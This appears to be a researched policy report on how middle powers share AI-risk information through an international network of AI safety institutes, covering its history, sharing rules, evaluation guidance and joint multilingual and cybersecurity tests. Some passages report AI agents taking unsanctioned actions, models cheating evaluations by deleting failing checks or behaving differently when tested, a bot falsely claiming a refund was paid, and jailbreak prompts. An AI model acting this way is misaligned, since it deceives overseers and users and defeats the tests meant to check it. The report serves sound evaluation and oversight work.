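# Informal networks through which middle powers share information on AI risks

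## Which states share information on AI risks, and through what networks?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. People elsewhere use these models or are affected when others use them. Serious risks include models helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks, and models acting against their operators' instructions. Governments of countries without a frontier developer still have to work out how large these risks are, and they get much of their information from others.

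Governments share information on AI risks partly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or simply the Network), which is not based on a treaty. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2024 they have traded test methods and results, and run some tests jointly, through bodies usually known as AI safety institutes, which are public offices that test advanced models and study their risks. The group appears in older documents as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, its name until December 2025.

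### Why most governments depend on others

Training largely determines what an AI model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) points out that no single product makes these abilities visible. A health ministry can learn about a hospital chatbot by inspecting it, but finding out whether the underlying model could plan a cyberattack requires an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation takes access to the model, computing power, and staff who know how to draw out the model's full abilities. Before release, the developer controls access, and for most governments the developer is a foreign company that they "cannot license or tax" (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026).

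Some information about AI risks emerges only during testing. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported nineteen incidents, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. States without their own testing bodies could only read about these incidents afterwards.

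*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and recommends four ways to gain more control despite it. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align itself with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using systems from several places. These are mainly ways to control how AI enters a country's own economy. Aligning with Washington might also bring early information about new models, and sharing sovereignty might make testing affordable, but owning a data centre does not let a government find out what someone else's unreleased model can do.

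### What counts as a middle power

The states in this position are usually called "middle powers", a term with no agreed definition. Different scholars of international relations have defined it by military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in multilateral bodies, or whether a state describes itself as a middle power. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues take his usage as their starting point.

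Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how companies deploy models there. They take their threshold for a frontier model from California's Senate Bill 53, which sets it at more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. A jurisdiction qualifies as a middle power if, by 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold. They reject wealth as a test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

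This definition is clearer than most, but some countries are hard to classify. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their computing power below the threshold, so both countries still count as middle powers. One larger training run in Paris would exclude France. Britain is hard to classify for a different reason, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but its parent company is American. The paper also gives each jurisdiction a composite score based on factors such as economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure and role in international AI governance. Scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap wider than 0.55, so there is no natural break in the list to mark where middle powers begin.

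For most purposes, a middle power can be defined more loosely as a state that has real diplomatic, economic or technical weight but does not lead AI development the way the United States and China do. By either definition, nine of the Network's ten members are middle powers, if the EU counts as a state. The tenth is the United States, so the Network has never been exclusively a middle-power group. American officials hosted its launch and were the first to chair it.

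The Network also leaves out many middle powers. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, eleven have no seat of their own: Brazil, Chile, Germany, India, Israel, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Germany is represented through the EU. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East have no members.

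### How the Network grew

The Network is an informal group of government bodies that meet regularly and work together without a treaty. The group has no legal personality apart from its members, and they owe one another no binding duties, so a member can keep a test result to itself without breaking any rule. By contrast, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, also from 2024, is a treaty that states sign and ratify.

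The network's founding text, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is loosely worded. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued it on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, which followed the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. They expressed a "shared intent" to work toward a common scientific understanding of AI safety. The steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and creating tests together. The leaders set no deadline or budget. At the end, they stated an ambition to develop an international network "among key partners".

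The network's members differ slightly from the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU, according to IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a think tank commentary published before the network's first meeting. France takes part both in its own right and as part of the EU. Kenya did not sign in Seoul but is a member. In September, the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, announced that it would be the last to join for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank.

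The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, published the American announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The ten members adopted a mission statement describing themselves as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) and picked three urgent topics: synthetic content such as deepfakes, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and the United States pledged $3.8 million. All of the money was for research, with none for a common office or staff.

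After a second meeting in Paris in February 2025, the members met in Vancouver that July. Goo (2025) reported in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* that Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the US institute under President Biden, had resigned by then, and that the United States still held the chair but had nobody filling it. The members chose Oliver Ilott, then head of the British institute, to take over as chair in November. The Australian Department of Industry's list of participants in the Vancouver meeting does not include Kenya.

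The Network's members also argued about its name. Britain had by then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had put "Standards" in the title of the American one. According to Goo, each wanted the Network to replace "Safety" in its name with "Security" or "Standards". Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected. The head of the Korean institute said in an interview (Yoo 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*) that the proposal failed but the members agreed to keep working together despite their diverging national approaches.

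The network eventually dropped "Safety" from its name. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the new name from a draft document that described a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. A UK Government press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, confirmed the change and called Britain the Network Coordinator, whereas earlier reports had referred to a chair. The new name includes neither "Security" nor "Standards" and looks like a compromise.

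The Network's work probably changed less than its new name suggests. Members had been running joint tests and arguing over test methods from the start, which "measurement" and "evaluation" describe well enough. But the scope did narrow. Deepfakes had been one of the three topics at the San Francisco meeting and had drawn most of the publicised funding, and Australia and Canada were still leading a Network research agenda on AI-generated content in the summer of 2025. The public accounts of the 2026 meetings are almost entirely about how to evaluate models well.

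The fifth meeting took place in India in February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, although India is not a member. That month the Network published a list of agreed points and open questions about evaluation. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) records that the heads of the institutes also discussed how the Network should run in future. In July the members met in Seoul, where the idea for the Network had started two years earlier. They had just finished their first best-practice document for evaluators, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced more such guidance, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

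The group has met six times in twenty months, and every meeting after San Francisco took place alongside an AI summit or a major machine-learning conference. This is cheap, and it puts officials in the same city as the researchers they want to talk to. It also means the group's regular schedule follows the conference calendar.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, describes Britain as coordinator "in 2026". By early December, no announcement was easy to find of who would coordinate in 2027 or of any meeting after Seoul.

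### Ten members, very different institutes

The ten members' AI safety bodies differ in size, in their place within government and in what they can demand of a company. The staff figures below are Japan AISI's rough estimates from March 2026.

| Body | Staff | Place in government | Hold over model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about 200 | inside a ministry | no legal duty on developers to undergo tests |
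| US institute (CAISI) | about 60 | in NIST, under the Department of Commerce | voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | about 60 | in the European Commission | the Commission is in charge of the AI Act, which binds developers |
| Japan AISI | about 30, some part-time | secretariat in a public IT agency, under direction from ministries | no legal duty on developers to undergo tests |

UK AISI is the best equipped of the four. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The American body has an operating budget of $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that advocates increasing it. If both figures are right, Britain spends roughly five or six times as much as the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based.

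Money is not the only factor, because the American institute also has the companies close by. In May 2026 the Miami Herald reported that the institute had agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that had since been renegotiated. The companies take part voluntarily. When the U.S. Department of Commerce recast the institute in 2025, it directed it to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

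It has also been the least settled of the four. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). NIST's website now has a page for it under a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In June 2026 a US senator, Budd (2026), wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The letter does not establish that the reports were true. The possibility still matters a good deal to the other nine members, since nothing in an informal network would oblige Washington to keep sharing.

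There is no sign that the United States has left the network. NIST published its own notice of the February list of agreed points (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*), and UK AISI still counted the United States as a member in July.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) describes itself as a "virtual organization". Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations share the work, and the Cabinet Office and the ministries set policy. These organisations have different rules for handling information, and Japan AISI says the layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. It also struggles to hire, partly because of limits on civil servants' terms of employment. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet adopted a plan to roughly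 double the institute's staff, which would still leave it less than a third the size of its British counterpart.

The sharpest legal difference is between the EU and everyone else. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They also found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample power to act on their findings. (The United States was not in the sample, but its agreements are also voluntary.) When the Network's members discuss a worrying result, the EU's representatives therefore come from an institution that can make legal demands in response, while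 most of the others can only inform their ministers and the company.

### Other channels

Governments also share information outside the Network, which is the most developed of these groupings for testing. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, probably has the widest membership. Under it, the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, runs a framework through which AI companies report on their own practices, as candidly as they choose. By April 2025 nineteen companies had made submissions that researchers could analyse, according to the programme of a Japan AISI event. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample belong to the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a wider group of states. The Process and the Network also overlap in people. Japan AISI held its event in Vancouver in July 2025, in the same week as the Network's meeting, and its director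 closed the event with remarks on working with the Network.

States also share information through the International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Its advisory panel has places for nominees of thirty nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU. The official list of the panel, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes nominees from Brazil and Chile, neither of which is in the Network. Panel members advise the report's chair and are supposed to spread its findings at home. This channel reaches far more countries than the Network does, but a published synthesis conveys information more slowly than a call between two testing teams.

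Governments also meet in pairs, and these meetings can cover more sensitive matters. In January 2026 the US State Department ran a four-day technical exchange at the Korean institute in Pangyo, near Seoul, on what AI means for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. About thirty Korean researchers attended, along with eleven Americans from the State Department, CAISI, and the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), a workshop notice in Korean. The exchange followed up a workshop at Livermore the previous August, and much of the early discussion was about biology. Japan AISI reported in March 2026 that members of the Network were exploring more technical cooperation in pairs.

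## What information do the members share, and what do they hold back?

Each member of the Network decides what to share, within limits set by its government and the companies it works with. The members publish a good deal about how to test AI models but very little about what they tell one another in private.

### Five kinds of information

Members can share test methods and tools most easily, because company secrets and security rules rarely prevent it. UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar package called Moonshot. Both include many public tests, so a small institute can start work without writing everything itself. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is harder to share because a criminal could use the same methods to draw out a dangerous ability.

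Members share results on named models less freely, though these results are more useful to governments. Before a model's release, only the developer and the few outsiders it has given access know the results. Among the Network's members, those outsiders are mostly the British and American institutes. If a ministry in Nairobi or Canberra learned that a model due next month could find security holes on its own, it could warn hospitals and banks. But the developer sets terms for access, and an institute that passes on results without permission may not get the next model. Once the model is on sale, any institute with an account and a budget can run its own tests, though a government may still classify results that bear on weapons or cyberattacks.

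Until recently, even well-placed testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's 2026 post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. Apollo, a company that tests models for developers, argues that some of the worst risks of losing control of a model may arise while the developer is using it internally, often long before release. If so, a result that one government passes to another on release day may already be months late.

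Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Developers, and the institutes and firms that try to break safeguards, know the most about their weaknesses. The model's developer also gains the most from a report of a weakness, because it can fix the problem. Other governments also have reason to want the report, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. But sharing the report risks misuse, because a method for getting around a safeguard, called a jailbreak, may work for anyone who reads it.

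Reports on AI incidents are held by the companies and testers involved, but anyone running similar tests can learn from them. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI published nineteen cases of unsanctioned action by AI agents, which other institutes could learn from. Reports of break-ins at AI companies are harder to share because a detailed account may show other thieves where to look. Governments also lack a common definition of an AI incident, so two governments could count the same event differently.

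Companies hold the remaining kind of information, which includes how they trained a model and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They disclose it only in confidence, and the agreements restrict it because competitors would gain most from it. Companies also invite testers in for their own reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessments as bespoke work in specialised fields or extra capacity during intensive testing. A company that brings in testers for those purposes has little need to show a foreign government the results.

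### Thurnherr's proposal

Early in the Network's life, Thurnherr (2025) tried to turn these considerations into a rule. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, she asked what the British and American institutes should share with the other members. She wrote from the position of these institutes, the two with frontier companies in their own jurisdictions, and judged each kind of information mainly by whether sharing it would benefit the two institutes.

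She saw three benefits for them. If institutes test in similar ways, companies face fewer conflicting demands and are less able to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness also builds trust, which the two governments may need later for closer cooperation. And other institutes can contribute more if they do not have to repeat work that London or Washington has already done.

She set two main risks against this. Companies that volunteer information may stop if an institute spreads it too widely. Leaks could also help hostile states or criminals, and it is often hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous, because work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. She also mentioned smaller drawbacks, including the staff time required and a research "monoculture" in which nobody checks anybody else's methods.

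Under her procedure, an institute with useful information to share asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is clearly yes, it should keep the information from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, it should decide case by case.

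| Thurnherr's tier | What she put in it | Public record since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software, definitions of an AI incident | Joint guidance on automated tests in July 2026; no published common definition of an incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Joint tests by several members; a British-American paper on analysing test logs |
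| "High Trust": keep from the Network for now | Test results and model access before release, proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | No public sign of sharing across the whole Network; some sensitive exchanges in pairs |

The results of pre-release tests belong in the most restricted tier until the company launches the model, and then move to the middle tier. This is a sensible way to protect a commercial secret, but it means that a middle power doesn't get the results until the model is released.

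The members' public sharing has mostly followed the pattern she proposed. They have shared standards and software freely, and the American workshops with Korean researchers on chemical, biological and nuclear threats fit her suggestion that sensitive matters be shared with one ally at a time. There is no public record of sharing in the top tier, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since private sharing would leave no public trace. The slow progress on incident definitions is more surprising, because she classed them among the easiest things to share. The glossary of the July 2026 guidance has no entry for an incident.

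Thurnherr's assumptions about who holds the information are now less accurate. She assumed that the British and American institutes chose what to pass on. According to reports in June 2026, someone had directed the American centre to stop publishing its findings. If so, the centre was not making that choice itself. The EU could now also be a source of information, because its AI Act puts legal duties on developers. Thurnherr expected changes of this sort. She wrote that staying on good terms with companies might become less valuable if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure, and that her framework would need frequent revision.

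The larger change came in autumn 2026, when companies began giving private organisations much closer access. In September several heads of frontier companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

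These assessors may learn things about unreleased models that most of the ten member governments do not know, and they have no obligations to the Network. What they can disclose depends largely on their contracts. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred people, asks that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. If companies accept those terms, a government outside the United States could read the findings without a diplomatic channel. Otherwise, the information will stay confidential, and only a few more people will have it.

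### Eight agreements and five open questions

The members have made the most progress on how to run and report tests. Their February 2026 list of eight areas of consensus and five open questions came out of workshops at the San Diego meeting.

According to UK AISI, the members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it. Evaluators should describe their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should choose test conditions that fit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Even with little money, they should check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts. They should report each evaluation separately, explain the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow, and make the results more robust, for example by estimating their uncertainty. They should also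 consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

Most of this would be unremarkable in an established science. The agreement among ten governments is still useful, because an official in Ottawa now has some shared grounds for judging a report from Tokyo.

The open questions are harder:

- Should an evaluation start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm?
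- What should evaluators test first when they are short of money, people and time?
- What information should they share, and what should they keep back?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

Fifteen months after the network's launch, its members had not settled what to share, although the network exists partly to share information. They saw little difficulty with harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure. With dangerous abilities, openness about the method could help someone else reproduce them.

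### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

Five months later, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of the agreed points into *Best Practice* (2026), a twenty-page practical guide for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. Every page is marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three security classifications, and anyone can download the guide.

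The guide covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks a model's answers. The members left out tests of safeguards and of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not, and advice on building new tests and interpreting results. The omitted topics include most of the material that would be dangerous to publish and much of what a government worried about a new model would most want to know. The members may cover some of them in the further guidance they plan.

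An institute comparing three models' ability to answer graduate-level science questions, for example, would first write down its purpose, since choosing a model for a university requires a different test from judging the risk of misuse. It would then define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out, and check that the test measures it. If the institute skips this check, a model that can answer the questions but uses the wrong format will appear unable to answer them.

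Next the institute chooses a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions. It reads some of the questions and checks how others have used the benchmark. If all the leading models score near the top, the benchmark is "saturated" and its scores no longer show which model is better. If the questions have been public for years, the models may have seen the answers in training, a problem that evaluators call contamination. The institute also has to decide whether software can mark the answers fairly. The Network advises comparing a sample of the automatic marks with human ones.

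To keep results comparable, the guidance requires an institute to mark every model's answers by the same rules. The institute need not prompt every model in the same way, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. An institute looking for the upper limit of each model's ability may therefore adapt its prompts to each. As a result, two institutes can report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake, and a colleague abroad needs to see the settings to know why.

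Adapting prompts in this way is part of elicitation, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting them until the score on the final questions goes up has tuned the prompts to those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential errors, and prevents it by splitting the questions into three separate groups. The suggested starting point is two to five questions for free experiment, roughly 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% to be used only once, for the reported score. With 200 questions, the institute might use four, 147 and 49. With a very large set of questions, the proportions matter less than the absolute numbers.

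The institute also records how much reasoning it allowed the model, whether safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The company matters because the same model can have different abilities on different providers' servers, for instance if one provider has compressed it to save money. The model needs to attempt each question several times, since its answers vary even at the setting that should make them most predictable.

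The institute starts with a small test run to catch faults before the full one. It keeps complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of how the marking software reached its decisions, and it records the exact versions of the model and the test code. Someone else could not check the result from the average score alone. These records make verification much easier, but they are sensitive whenever the test concerns something dangerous. For example, a full log of a successful cyber test may be more useful to an attacker than the published score.

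Debugging is mostly reading those logs for signs that the score is misleading. Some models cheat by looking up the answers online or deleting the checks they are failing. Others behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which they may do without mentioning it. Software can search thousands of transcripts for such behaviour, but people should check a sample of what it flags. The institute should also compare its scores with the developer's and investigate any large gap, which may come from a faulty copy of the model.

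The guidance draws heavily on an American draft standard, NIST AI 800-2, and on a paper about log analysis by the British and American institutes. This is how Thurnherr hoped her bottom tier would work. The most experienced institutes have shared a method with the others at little risk to themselves, and an institute that follows it should find it easier to have its results taken seriously in London and Washington.

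### Canada's case for selective disclosure

Alongside the guidance, individual members published papers on the questions left open in February. The Canadian institute addressed sharing in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The institute's starting position is that evaluators should be as open as possible. At a minimum, it says, they should state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

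The paper illustrates why the limits around a score matter. A model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74% and 89% on other questions of the same kind, so a rival with 87 correct may be no better. By a similar calculation, the model in the earlier example that got 41 of the 49 final questions right (84%) could score anywhere from about 71% to 91%. A government that hears only "84%" could easily read too much into a small difference between scores.

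The Canadian institute calls the exceptions to openness selective disclosure. An evaluator publishes the aim and general method of a test but withholds details that would aid misuse or spoil the test. It can withhold three kinds of material: test questions that contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that would lose their value if developers trained on them. Instead of publishing dangerous questions, the evaluator can explain how it wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish harmless imitations.

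Developers can use a published sample of test questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, so withholding only a small portion does little to prevent contamination. ISED concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share, and suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's members are well placed to keep private test sets. Evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

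The amount of detail shared depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies can receive more under controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The Canadian institute treats the Network's members as trusted bodies and would let evaluators send them jailbreak methods over secure channels. Thurnherr was more cautious and would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because they could leak.

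The difference probably arises partly because Thurnherr was advising the two institutes with the most to lose from a leak, while Canada depends more on what others send it. The Canadian position would help middle powers more, but the paper does not explain how an evaluator should check that all ten members can keep a secret. Selective disclosure is also in tension with the February agreement that others should be able to repeat a test. Letting a second institute repeat it with the withheld material would partly solve this, though outsiders would then have to trust two institutes instead of one.

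### Whole systems and small budgets

The Singapore AI Safety Institute addressed a different gap. Most people use a model only as part of a system, such as a bank's chatbot, which adds company documents, filters and sometimes the ability to take actions. The institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a company has built it into a product. A customer-service bot might invent a refund policy or falsely claim to have paid a refund.

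The institute advises evaluators to identify which failures matter for the system and to test it in realistic conditions, with its filters and tools in place but cut off from live accounts. Test cases should resemble what real users ask, including malicious users. For an agent, evaluators should examine both the outcome and how the agent reached it, and compare what it did with what it claims to have done. No universal pass mark exists, so evaluators can name some failures they will not accept even once and judge the rest against an earlier version, a similar system or human performance.

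This advice draws on practical work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which 17 organisations that use AI applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The institute also ran a test of agents with its Korean counterpart. System testing suits middle powers well, because the hospital or bank that runs a system is within their jurisdiction even when the developer of the model is not. Confidentiality remains a problem, though, because the operator now holds the secrets and may insist that testers work on its premises. Results also depend so much on context that a Kenyan regulator may learn little from a finding about a Singaporean bank.

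France contributes advice on testing with too little money, staff or access. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, France's institute, INESIA, groups four existing public bodies and has no legal personality. In UK AISI's summary, INESIA recommends first settling what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If no plausible result would change that step, the money is better spent elsewhere. Evaluators should then begin with light tests, go deeper only where they see a signal, and state the limits of what they did.

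A light test may miss an ability that only patient elicitation would bring out. The Network's July guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. EU officials have worked on a related problem for the AI Act, which requires the most advanced developers to assess their models. They co-wrote a paper on how to get useful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

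### A worked example

In 2026, governments faced a model that was unusually good at discovering flaws in software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose first that a member institute finds the same ability in a model already on sale. If the institute applies the Canadian paper's distinctions between audiences and Thurnherr's two questions, it could divide its finding roughly as follows.

| Part of the finding | Who could receive it | Why |
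|---|---|---|
| The conclusion, with a score and margin of error | The public | People who defend computer networks need to know, and the score alone teaches nobody how to attack |
| The purpose of the test, the model version, an outline of the method and its limits | The public | Outsiders can judge how far to trust the conclusion |
| How the testers brought out the model's full ability | All members, over a secure channel | Other institutes can repeat the test on this model and the next one |
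| Complete logs of the successful runs | One ally with the skill to check them and the means to protect them | They allow a thorough check, but a leak could give attackers a set of instructions |
| Flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet | No other government; only the people who maintain the software | They can repair the flaws, and every additional recipient adds risk |
| Private test questions | Nobody outside the institute | The questions lose their value if they reach a developer's training data |
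| What the developer disclosed in confidence about building the model | Nobody | Other governments can protect themselves without it, and a breach could end the institute's access |

Some of these choices are debatable. A cautious institute might send the elicitation method to only one ally, because the method is harder to keep secure among ten governments than between two. A bolder one might let several members read the logs on its own computers, so that no copy leaves the building. The answers can also change over time, since the maintainers can publish a flaw once most users have installed the fix.

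Suppose that the developer has not yet released the model and gave the institute access under a voluntary agreement. That agreement may forbid the institute to share even the first line of the table, although the other nine governments would gain most from hearing the conclusion at this stage, while they still had time to prepare. The institute could ask the developer for permission to send a warning that leaves out the model's name and any account of the method, but the developer could refuse.

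## What have the members' joint tests of AI models found?

The members' joint tests have so far used models that outsiders could already download or reach over the internet, which avoids the problem of testing unreleased ones. The Network has published three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea have since run another test together.

| Exercise | Members | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
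| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore ran it | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | All ten, in some role | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages; about 130,800 cybersecurity runs |
| Agents, July 2025 | All except the United States | Four unnamed models, two for each half | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
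| Singapore–Korea, June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 office and customer-service tasks, 720 runs |

Developers have long since replaced the models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. The results about method are more lasting, especially how often careful institutes got different results from the same test.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

The pilot took place in October and November 2024, just before the Network's launch. The three institutes picked public benchmarks that the best models had probably mastered, because they wanted to compare methods and did not expect to learn anything new about the model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

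On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore, Britain and the United States all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. But Singapore got 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

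The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, was wider and had a different cause. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, on a scale that combines two measures of accuracy. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions. The Americans spent longer on theirs, made them more detailed and had the model reason before answering. None of the teams had made a mistake, but the American score was closer to the model's best performance.

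The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the reasoning in the worked examples was only in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages

For the next exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set.

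Singapore ran both models in every language. A separate language model, known as a judge, marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people fluent in the language then marked it again. Where they disagreed, the human mark counted. On average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. (The published results do not identify which model was which.)

The models' average safety scores were slightly lower in most other languages than in English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of the English score. Against jailbreaks, however, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the English score was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

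The judge's marks differed from the human markers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%, so the problem also affected languages with plenty of training data. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the answer, but the human marker failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

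Translation also caused problems, because even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. A prompt about a Japanese celebrity means little to Telugu speakers, and a literal translation can leave English names in the middle of a sentence. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that some prompts written to test misuse no longer did so.

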